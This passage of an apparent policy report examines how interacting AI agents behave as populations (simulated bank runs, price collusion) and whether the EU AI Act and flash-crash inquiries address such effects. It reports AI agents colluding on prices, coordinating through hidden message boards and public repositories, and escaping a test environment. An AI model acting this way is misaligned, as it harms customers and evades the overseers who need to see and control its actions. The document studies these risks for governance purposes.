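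where *θ* measures the strength of the economy from 0 to 1 and *W* is the number who withdraw. The factor 1.25 reflects the fund's losses when it has to sell assets early. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only about 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Staying is the better choice as long as fewer than 20 others leave. For values of *θ* between 0.5 and about 0.77, it is stable for everyone to stay and also for everyone to withdraw.

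The researchers tested two kinds of artificial investor. One used Q-learning, a simple method that learns by trial and error which action pays best. The other was DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasoned from a written description of the game. When only one investor was active, each kind switched from withdrawing to staying at about *θ* = 0.5, as theory predicts. In groups of 30, the Q-learners all withdrew below about 0.56 and all stayed above it. In the middle range, some language-model investors withdrew and others stayed, because copies with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. They coordinated much better when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*.

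Adding a risk that the fund would default, without changing the average payoff, barely changed how the language-model investors behaved. But the Q-learners now withdrew even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. Losses from defaults had lowered their estimate of what staying was worth, and they then stayed too rarely to correct that estimate.

The researchers' test of a lone investor, which did not include default, would have missed all of this. Better individual tests could have caught some of it. The Q-learners' bias after defaults does not require other investors, so a lone learner that experienced defaults should develop it too. The language-model investors never communicated, and each decided in a separate call to the model, so an assessor could reproduce their split by telling one agent that it is among 30 investors and asking it the same question many times.

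That split also shows that agents on the same model do not always behave alike, though they often do. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started a software project together gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents that shared a job queue all tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Groups can also develop shared habits that their members lack at the start. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a population of language-model agents developed a collective bias that the agents did not show individually.

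### Price collusion

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without communicating. In a simulated market with two firms, Q-learning sellers settled on prices above the competitive level. If one seller cut its price, the other responded with a cut of its own, and both later returned to the high price. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents also set high prices in the same market when told only to maximise long-run profit.

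In both studies, every seller used the same algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) instead tested mixed markets of four sellers, using cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The sellers could not communicate. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, for 200 rounds per run. Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about 1.33 and a cartel 2.05. Each seller has an incentive to undercut the cartel price, because cutting its own price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

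When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a cartel would make, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, but customers did not benefit, because GPT's prices drifted above even the cartel level. Mixing models made no significant difference to collusion on average, and only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than the single-model results would suggest, and markets with Claude less. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect mixed markets to be more competitive. If sellers differ in patience, the least patient has more to gain from undercutting the rest.

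Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others priced a few cents below it. A regulator who held the price leader liable would miss the sellers who profited most. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning set as low as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

How a seller deploys its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a price each round kept prices high. When the competing agents all saw only a summary of their own past profits and revised their pricing every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine the deployment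 as well as the model and its instructions. A provider's certificate could not cover the deployment unless it fixed what market data the deployer may connect to the agent.

Communication makes collusion easier, but agents can also collude without it. When Anthropic gave three to eight competing AI sellers a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched one another's public prices to the penny. Telling agents not to collude may not be enough to prevent it. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which such an instruction did not reduce collusion between two sellers, but outside enforcement did.

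A test of one seller alone cannot reveal collusion, because there is no other seller to collude with. Testing an agent against copies of itself would be informative because the models Lee tested differed so much, but it would not show what happens when the agent interacts with a Gemini seller.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

The experiments described above involved between two and 52 agents, in settings that researchers had often designed to create conflict. They show what can happen but not how often. Auditors face the separate problem of whether such simulations predict real behaviour. Much of the evidence is also tied to Anthropic, which ran some of the experiments and supported both *Aligning AI Teams* and *Worse Together* through its fellowship programme.

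Some real incidents resemble the experiments. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews three. During a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents used file names in an internal software store as a hidden message board while they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. A hacking group used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks for different agents. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

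In each case, the agents that worked together had a single operator. The OpenAI agents and the copies of Mythos 5 were under test or doing internal tasks rather than serving customers. These are therefore not failures of an open population, although some agents formed groups their operators had not intended. Individual testing might have caught part of the problem at OpenAI. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, which would be a defect in that agent. But the agents also used the board to share attack methods, and a test of one agent could not have measured what the group could do with those methods.

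Evidence about agents with different owners is thinner. Anthropic based its experiment with the three programming languages on behaviour it had seen in real use, but it does not say whose agents were involved. The clearest field evidence comes from older pricing software at German petrol stations. In a 2024 study that Lee cites, Assad and colleagues found that in local markets with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. A regulator certifying one station's software on its own could not have known whether margins would rise, because that depended on what the other station was using.

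## What does the EU AI Act assess, and does it reach interaction?

The EU AI Act's main duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Setting fuel prices is not a high-risk use, so pricing software for petrol stations would need no assessment under the Act, however much it raised drivers' bills. Several provisions mention a high-risk system's interaction with other systems, but each binds the provider of one system, so no provider has to assess how agents from different companies behave as a population. The earliest of these duties take effect in December 2027.

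### One system with one purpose

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element of this definition. The definition sets no limit on a system's size, so three linked agents could be three systems or one, and what the provider must assess depends on how they are counted.

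Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as employment, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system with a listed purpose is exempt if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and does something minor such as a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption.

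Few of the experiments with interacting agents involved high-risk uses. The panel that judged loan applications would be high-risk, because Annex III covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The sepsis software would probably count as a medical device. The sellers that kept prices high, the shopping agents, and the agents that shared a computing budget would not be high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an agent sold for all purposes as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggests that the agent is suitable for them.

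The Act's risk classification can put the two sides of an interaction in different categories. In the draft guidelines, an employer's system for ranking applicants is high-risk, but an applicant's tool for tailoring a CV to the vacancy is not, because the applicant controls it and uses it outside the selection process. If thousands of applicants use the same tool and their CVs become hard to tell apart, the provider of the ranking system has to deal with the consequences, while the provider of the CV tool has no high-risk duties.

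### When linked agents count as one system

Without a rule on what counts as one system, a provider could split a high-risk system into modules that each looked harmless. The draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, would prevent this. When several AI systems jointly influence a decision about an individual, "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system" for classification. A module that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption if the combined system affects key aspects of a high-risk decision. The European Commission expressly applies this rule to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A procedural function can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

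This would matter for the loan panel, whose approval rates depended on the order in which the agents spoke. Because the panel counts as one system, its provider has to assess the whole chain.

The rule does not extend to populations, because it applies only when somebody intends the linked agents to serve the high-risk purpose. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Mila research institute in Quebec, Nugteren makes the same point about agents that interact across company boundaries.

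The draft also leaves some doubt about who the provider is when a customer links agents bought from several companies. Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's duties if, for example, it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

The classification guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were apparently still a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

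### Duties before sale

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. If an agent will normally deal with other agents, some of the resulting risks are foreseeable. Nugteren argues that as shared protocols spread and agents from different companies routinely work together, providers will find it harder to call such risks unforeseeable. But no provider can test its agent with every possible partner, and the Commission has not said how many are enough.

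Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce "through the development or design of the high-risk AI system" or by supplying technical information. Suppose five banks buy credit-scoring agents from five providers, and all five agents run on the same model. If one agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the other four may do the same. Each provider can make its own agent more accurate, but none can control how many of its rivals use that model. The duty also covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which do not obviously include higher prices, even though these hurt customers.

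Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, mentions interaction directly. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". A provider therefore has to consider what its agent will do when another agent sends late, contradictory or false information. The article does not clearly cover the agent's own effects on others, such as when an agent that is working correctly adds its orders to a surge that overwhelms a supplier.

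The same article covers feedback loops, but only in systems that keep learning after sale. Providers of these systems must limit the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". A typical case would be a recruitment system that learns from the records of people it previously recommended. The retailers' ordering agents neither learned nor showed bias, so this clause would not cover the loop among them that made their orders grow.

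Under Annex IV, providers' technical documentation must also describe, where applicable, how the system interacts with hardware or software, "including with other AI systems, that are not part of the AI system itself". An assessor can therefore see which outside systems the provider expected its agent to interact with. Nannini and colleagues likewise consider the foundation of compliance to be a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

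The provider must then show that the system meets the requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Article 43 prescribes an internal procedure "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", an officially recognised outside assessor. The provider checks its own quality management and documentation and confirms that it developed the system as documented. Biometric systems, the eighth area, may need a notified body, mainly when recognised standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them. Medical devices and other regulated products follow their own sector's procedures. Whoever does the assessment examines one system and relies on the provider's account of the other agents it will meet.

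### Duties after sale

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) limits that term to "a change to an AI system", so a new assessment is not required when only the agents around the system change.

Post-market monitoring partly makes up for this. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, they must include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". This is the Act's clearest reference to interaction, and it applies even if nobody foresaw the interaction before sale. But it gives a provider no right to see a rival's logs. Nugteren points out that providers also have no mechanism for sharing findings when a harmful pattern spans several systems. A provider might notice that its agent's requests often fail but not learn that another company's agent is crowding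 them out.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" makes it easier to include harm that passes through several agents. An incident can qualify even if the system did not malfunction. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The usual deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident.

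Finding the cause of a failure among interacting agents can be very hard. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues used AI models to work out which agent had made a group fail at its task, and at which step. The models identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of them. Newer models may do better, but everyone in the experiment had the full logs, whereas providers whose agents interact would each have only their own.

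The Commission has drafted guidance on these reports. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the draft explains how providers should assess causality. Nugteren objects that it gives users and researchers no way to report what they notice. Users and researchers may be the first to see that agents from many providers are all treating one group of people badly.

Under Article 82, when a high-risk system "complies with this Regulation" but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, a national authority must require the company responsible for the system to remove the risk. The authority could use this power against an agent that causes harm only when it interacts with other agents.

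The authority would still have to deal with systems one at a time. That would be awkward in a case like the German solar inverters, where no single device mattered and the remedy was to give identical devices different settings. The authority would also have to discover the problem, and the Act requires no one to supply data on a population as a whole.

### What applies in December 2026

Providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to meet any of these requirements, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered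 only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest were still in development, including those on risk management and robustness, which matter most for interaction. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Until they do, providers have no officially recognised test for resilience to "interaction with natural persons or other systems", and most will be assessing their own systems.

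Agents already have to comply with the transparency rules in Article 50, which took effect in August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Nugteren reports that under another set of draft guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to interact with a person. A job applicant would know that an agent had sent a message, but not how many other agents had influenced the decision.

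### Three agents that arrange job interviews

Suppose three companies each sell an agent. Agents A and B rank applicants and send interview invitations. Each invites 40 people a day and withdraws any invitation that nobody has confirmed within 24 hours. Agent C books the interviews and can arrange 60 a day. It leaves complicated bookings, such as those that need a sign-language interpreter, until last.

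With only A or only B, there are 40 invitations a day for 60 places, so every applicant gets an interview. With both, there are 80 invitations, so 20 lapse. C reaches applicants who need special arrangements last, so if eight of the 80 need them, all eight lose their interviews, compared with 12 of the other 72, or about 17%. The employers have a discrimination problem that did not appear when either hiring agent worked without the other.

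In the first version, one hospital links all three agents, using A to hire nurses and B to hire doctors. In the second, one hospital uses A, another uses B, and both use C as an outside booking service. The agents and the numbers are the same in both versions, but different duties apply.

| Duty | One hospital links all three | Two hospitals share the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 6) | One high-risk system, probably including C | A and B are each high-risk; C is probably exempt |
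| Risk management (9) | The provider must consider all 80 invitations | Each provider considers its own 40 and can foresee a slow booking agent, but not easily the other hospital's demand |
| Robustness (15) | Covers late confirmations within the system | Covers late confirmations from an outside agent |
| Assessment (43) | One self-assessment of the whole | Separate self-assessments of A and B |
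| Substantial modification (3(23)) | Adding B later may require a new assessment | The second hospital's purchase of B changes nothing for A |
| Monitoring (72) | One provider can trace the lapses to their cause | Each provider sees its own lapses but not the other's invitations |
| Incident reports (73) | One report can describe the whole failure | A's and B's providers can each report only a part |
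| Action despite compliance (82) | An order to the provider of the whole | Orders about A or B, but not about C |

In the one-hospital version, the main uncertainty is who the provider is. A company that packaged the agents and sold them under its own name would clearly be the provider. If the hospital linked them itself, it might become the provider and have to carry out an assessment it lacks the expertise for. Once the provider is settled, a single test at the expected volume would reveal the problem.

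In the two-hospital version, C is probably exempt, because the draft guidelines classify a purely logistical interview scheduler as performing a narrow procedural task. An ordinary assessment would have revealed that C has a limit of 60 bookings and leaves disabled applicants until last, but nobody has to do one, because C looks harmless on its own.

Article 15 could still prevent much of the harm. If A's provider tested A with a deliberately slow booking agent, the provider would find that A treats a delay as a lack of interest. The provider could then keep invitations open until the booking agent replied, without knowing anything about B or the other hospital. Some applicants would have to wait, since there would still be 80 invitations for 60 places, but they would not lose their chance. A good robustness standard could require this test for every hiring agent.

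### The models inside the agents

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, including the language models on which most agents run. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models as having systemic risk, and its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* lists autonomy and tool use among the factors that can be decisive.

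Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties already apply. Since August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 55 does not depend on a list of uses, so it can reach a model whose agents set prices or buy shares. The Act defines systemic risk partly as risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which fits correlated behaviour rather well. If thousands of agents share a model and a single input makes them all fail, the model's developer is better placed to find that input than any one agent's provider.

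The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act's rules for AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk, and its possible safety measures include techniques for making "ecosystems" of agents safe. However, developers have to act on these tendencies only as far as they contribute to a systemic risk. Agents that quietly raised hotel prices in one city would probably not pose such a risk.

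Nugteren argues that tests for such tendencies examine an individual model and cannot detect what arises only when models interact. This is partly right, since a developer can let copies of its own model trade with one another, as Lee did, but cannot learn from this how the model behaves alongside a rival's.

As evidence of the danger, Nugteren cites a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. Nugteren attributes the failure solely to interaction, but the study, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, concerns people who deliberately combine models to cause harm, so it is better evidence about misuse than about emergent behaviour.

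### Are the existing rules enough?

The Commission describes the Act's definitions as "sufficient to cover AI agents" but calls its own thinking on the subject "only preliminary". A spokesperson sounded more confident in September 2026, telling journalists that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The spokesperson was answering a question about a proposed slowdown in the development of advanced models, several of which had reached real companies' systems during tests. The answer had little to do with populations of agents.

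Even for those incidents, the experts Soares consulted disagreed about the AI Office's powers. The Act is product law centred on market entry, and it is unclear how far it applies to a model still in testing. Enforcement has also had gaps. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a required report about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

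Nannini and colleagues find the Act demanding but mostly workable for agents. In their view, lawmakers deliberately regulated what systems do rather than how engineers build them, so that the law would not need rewriting for each new design. The main obstacles for providers are missing guidance and unfinished standards, except where an agent's behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. But Nannini and colleagues also quote a prediction by The Future Society, a think tank, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

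Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act has a more basic problem. It tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. All three assumptions hold less well for agents, so rules built around individual products will probably miss risks that come from how people deploy them. Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society, so their criticism is not independent of the think tank's prediction about the standards.

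Nugteren notes that most agents are not high-risk under the Act, so their providers have few duties. But when these agents interact, or influence something that later feeds into a high-risk decision, they can jointly cause risks that "no individual provider is obligated to assess or mitigate". Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, does not think the Act should cover every such risk. Competition law may be a better remedy for agents that behave like a cartel, and sectors such as energy, health care and finance may need their own rules.

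These views are more compatible than they sound. The Commission is right that agents fall under the Act, and Nannini and colleagues are probably right that most providers can comply. Nugteren is also right that every provider could comply without anyone examining the population. How serious this is depends on how often separately controlled agents cause harm that the individual duties would miss, and there is little field evidence on that so far. The EU may return to the subject, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum considered AI agents as a possible topic for its work in November 2026.

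### What other governments assess

In 2026, Singapore published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Nugteren notes that the framework recognises system-wide risks when several agents interact, since one agent's mistake can quickly spread to the others. An organisation can apply this advice only to agents it controls, so in practice the framework deals with configurations.

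American state laws on advanced AI regulate the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which will also require annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit requirement as the first in any state.

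These laws do not depend on a list of uses, so they can cover a model whatever its agents do. But each developer is responsible only for its own models, and the threshold for harm is high. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Small losses spread across millions of transactions between different companies' agents would not qualify.

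## What did the flash crash inquiries blame?

Financial regulators have investigated several sudden crashes in markets where computer programs do much of the trading. The programs belong to rival firms and affect one another through prices, so they resemble a population of interacting AI agents. The most studied case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Investigators and researchers have variously blamed a large seller, high-frequency traders, broken links between markets and a man in London who placed fake orders. Crashes in 2012 and 2022 were easier to explain because each began with a mistake at one firm.

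### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two American agencies investigated the crash together: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their staff's joint report.

Investors were nervous about Greek debt that day, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Buy orders waiting in that market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would move the price more than usual.

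At 2:32, the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which the staff did not name, began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of as many contracts, which the firm had carried out partly by hand, took more than five hours.

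The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold little at any moment. They soon began to resell, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The selling algorithm counted these trades as ordinary volume, so it sold faster as they increased.

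| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%; high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had built up |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7%, to 1,056, and waiting buy orders shrink to about $58 million |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
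| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:45 | Many firms stop trading individual shares, and some shares collapse |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

Individual shares collapsed because a significant number of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell left the market, and some others offered worse prices. Many of these firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far, and their staff then had to decide whether to resume. They worried that the prices were errors, that exchanges would later cancel their trades, or that some catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the example of Accenture, which traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. One-cent trades were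 possible because market makers had to quote a price at all times, and those that had withdrawn left token "stub quotes" far from the real price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

A test of one firm's system would have passed the pause, since it protects the firm and normally does the market little harm. The damage came from many systems stopping together, as with the German solar inverters that switched off at 50.2 Hz. To predict it, an assessor would have needed to know every firm's threshold and roughly how long its staff would take to return, which no software test could provide. But an assessor could have objected to a one-cent quote for a $40 share without knowing about other firms.

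### How much did the seller matter?

Between 2:32 and 2:45, Waddell & Reed's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same period, investors reducing their holdings, including Waddell & Reed, sold a net total of more than 80,000, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm's sales, the two sides would have roughly balanced if everyone else had traded as they did. But after the trading pause, the algorithm sold its other 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. Its effect therefore depended heavily on who was willing to buy.

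An assessor could have seen from the settings that the algorithm ignored price, and a price limit might have prevented the crash. Replaying a calm day's trades would not have revealed the danger, because recorded volume doesn't react to the algorithm's own sales. A realistic test would need simulated traders who resell what they buy. If each contract the algorithm sells leads to five contracts of trading as others pass it on, the algorithm sells 9% of that volume, or 0.45 contracts, in the next minute, and the effect dies out. If each sale leads to 12 contracts of trading, the algorithm sells 1.08 in the next minute, and the selling accelerates. The tipping point is about 11 contracts, and the other traders determine whether a market is above or below it.

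*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) shifts attention from the seller to arbitrage. Arbitrageurs buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. If the E-mini falls below SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, they buy E-minis and sell SPY, so a seller of E-minis in effect reaches buyers in both markets. When arbitrage stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in the E-mini market.

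Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same shares drifted apart between exchanges just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were also the first to crash. At the widest gap, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Waddell & Reed sold most of its contracts after arbitrage had broken down. Yueshen and a fellow researcher think the seller became a victim of the crash, and estimate that selling after the breakdown cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order.

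The researchers call their evidence that gaps between exchanges helped cause the crash "suggestive", and there are reasons for caution. Arbitrage firms told SEC and CFTC staff that they were still buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares while prices fell. Heavy selling may also have produced the gaps, in which case they were not a separate cause. Aldrich and colleagues note that the researchers got their data on the large order from Waddell & Reed, which placed the order and had a stake in the findings.

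If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, no test of a single algorithm could have shown that arbitrage was about to fail, because arbitrage depends on many firms. An assessor could still have tested how a selling algorithm behaves once arbitrage has failed, by running it in an isolated market with few buyers. An algorithm that compared the E-mini's price with SPY's could have stopped selling when the gap opened. In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, Menkveld (2017) suggests monitoring the whole market for unusual gaps between exchanges. These appeared seconds before the fall, so there would be time only for an automatic response.

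### Did high-frequency traders make it worse?

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the futures exchange's records of which account was behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded the most while keeping their holdings small.

The 16 traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The researchers also compared changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second, and found the same pattern during the crash as before it, although the pattern did change for slower market makers. The high-frequency programs were therefore probably working as usual.

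The traders may still have made the fall worse. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further as they did. A way of trading that caused no trouble on 3 May could be harmful on 6 May because the rest of the market had changed. Kirilenko and colleagues measure how holdings and prices moved together but draw no conclusion about cause. Their data also leave out orders that never resulted in a trade, so they could not see how many offers to buy the traders had withdrawn.

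The study's findings largely agree with the joint report, but the two are not independent. The SEC and CFTC staff relied partly on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

An assessor who tested one of these programs would probably have approved it, because it kept its holdings small and so limited the firm's losses. Testing all 16 would have given more cause for concern, because together they could hold only about a twentieth of a 75,000-contract order. But the assessor would also have needed to know that such an order might arrive and who else would buy. As it turned out, other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, took up most of the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers.

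### The spoofing case

In 2015, American prosecutors and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*, which means placing orders he didn't intend to complete in order to mislead other traders. He allegedly kept large sell orders at prices too far above the market for anyone to accept, so that many more sellers seemed to be waiting than really were. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea did not settle whether his conduct caused the crash.

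Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini's order book millisecond by millisecond. They found the imbalance of distant sell orders, but also found that such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash and found that the joint report's explanation fit the data. They could not rule out that some firms' algorithms reacted to the fake orders by withdrawing from the market, because they had no access to those algorithms.

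Spoofing is misuse, and spoofers are unlikely to give assessors the software they really use. Assessors could test everyone else's algorithms by placing fake sell orders in a simulated market and checking whether the algorithms stop buying. This would identify the algorithms that fake orders affect most, but not how fragile the market is. In Aldrich and colleagues' own simulation, that fragility depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who use up waiting orders to slower investors who trade on what shares are worth.

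The same researchers noticed that reports of SPY trades arrived later and later from about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have left because they distrusted the data and returned once the labels let them see that it was late. In that case, the five-second pause contributed less to the recovery than is usually thought. Aldrich and colleagues call the idea preliminary, and the SEC and CFTC staff did not think data delays were the main cause. An assessor can easily test how one algorithm responds to late data, but not whether hundreds of firms will respond by leaving the market at the same time.

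### Two crashes that began in one firm

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In July 2012, a technician installing its new order-routing software on eight servers missed one. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), that server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once activated it. A counter had originally stopped the function when a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

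On 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Testing the new software would not have caught the fault, because it worked correctly on the seven servers that had it. A certificate for that version would have been accurate, but it would not have covered the eighth server, which did not have it. To catch the fault, a test had to cover every server as installed, including its unused code, but did not have to include any other firm's algorithms. An assessor looking at Knight alone could also have found that it had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving its router with those coming in.

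The market's part was small by comparison. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks, but Knight's trades made up over half the volume in each. A firm trading on that scale will move prices even if nobody else does anything unusual. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

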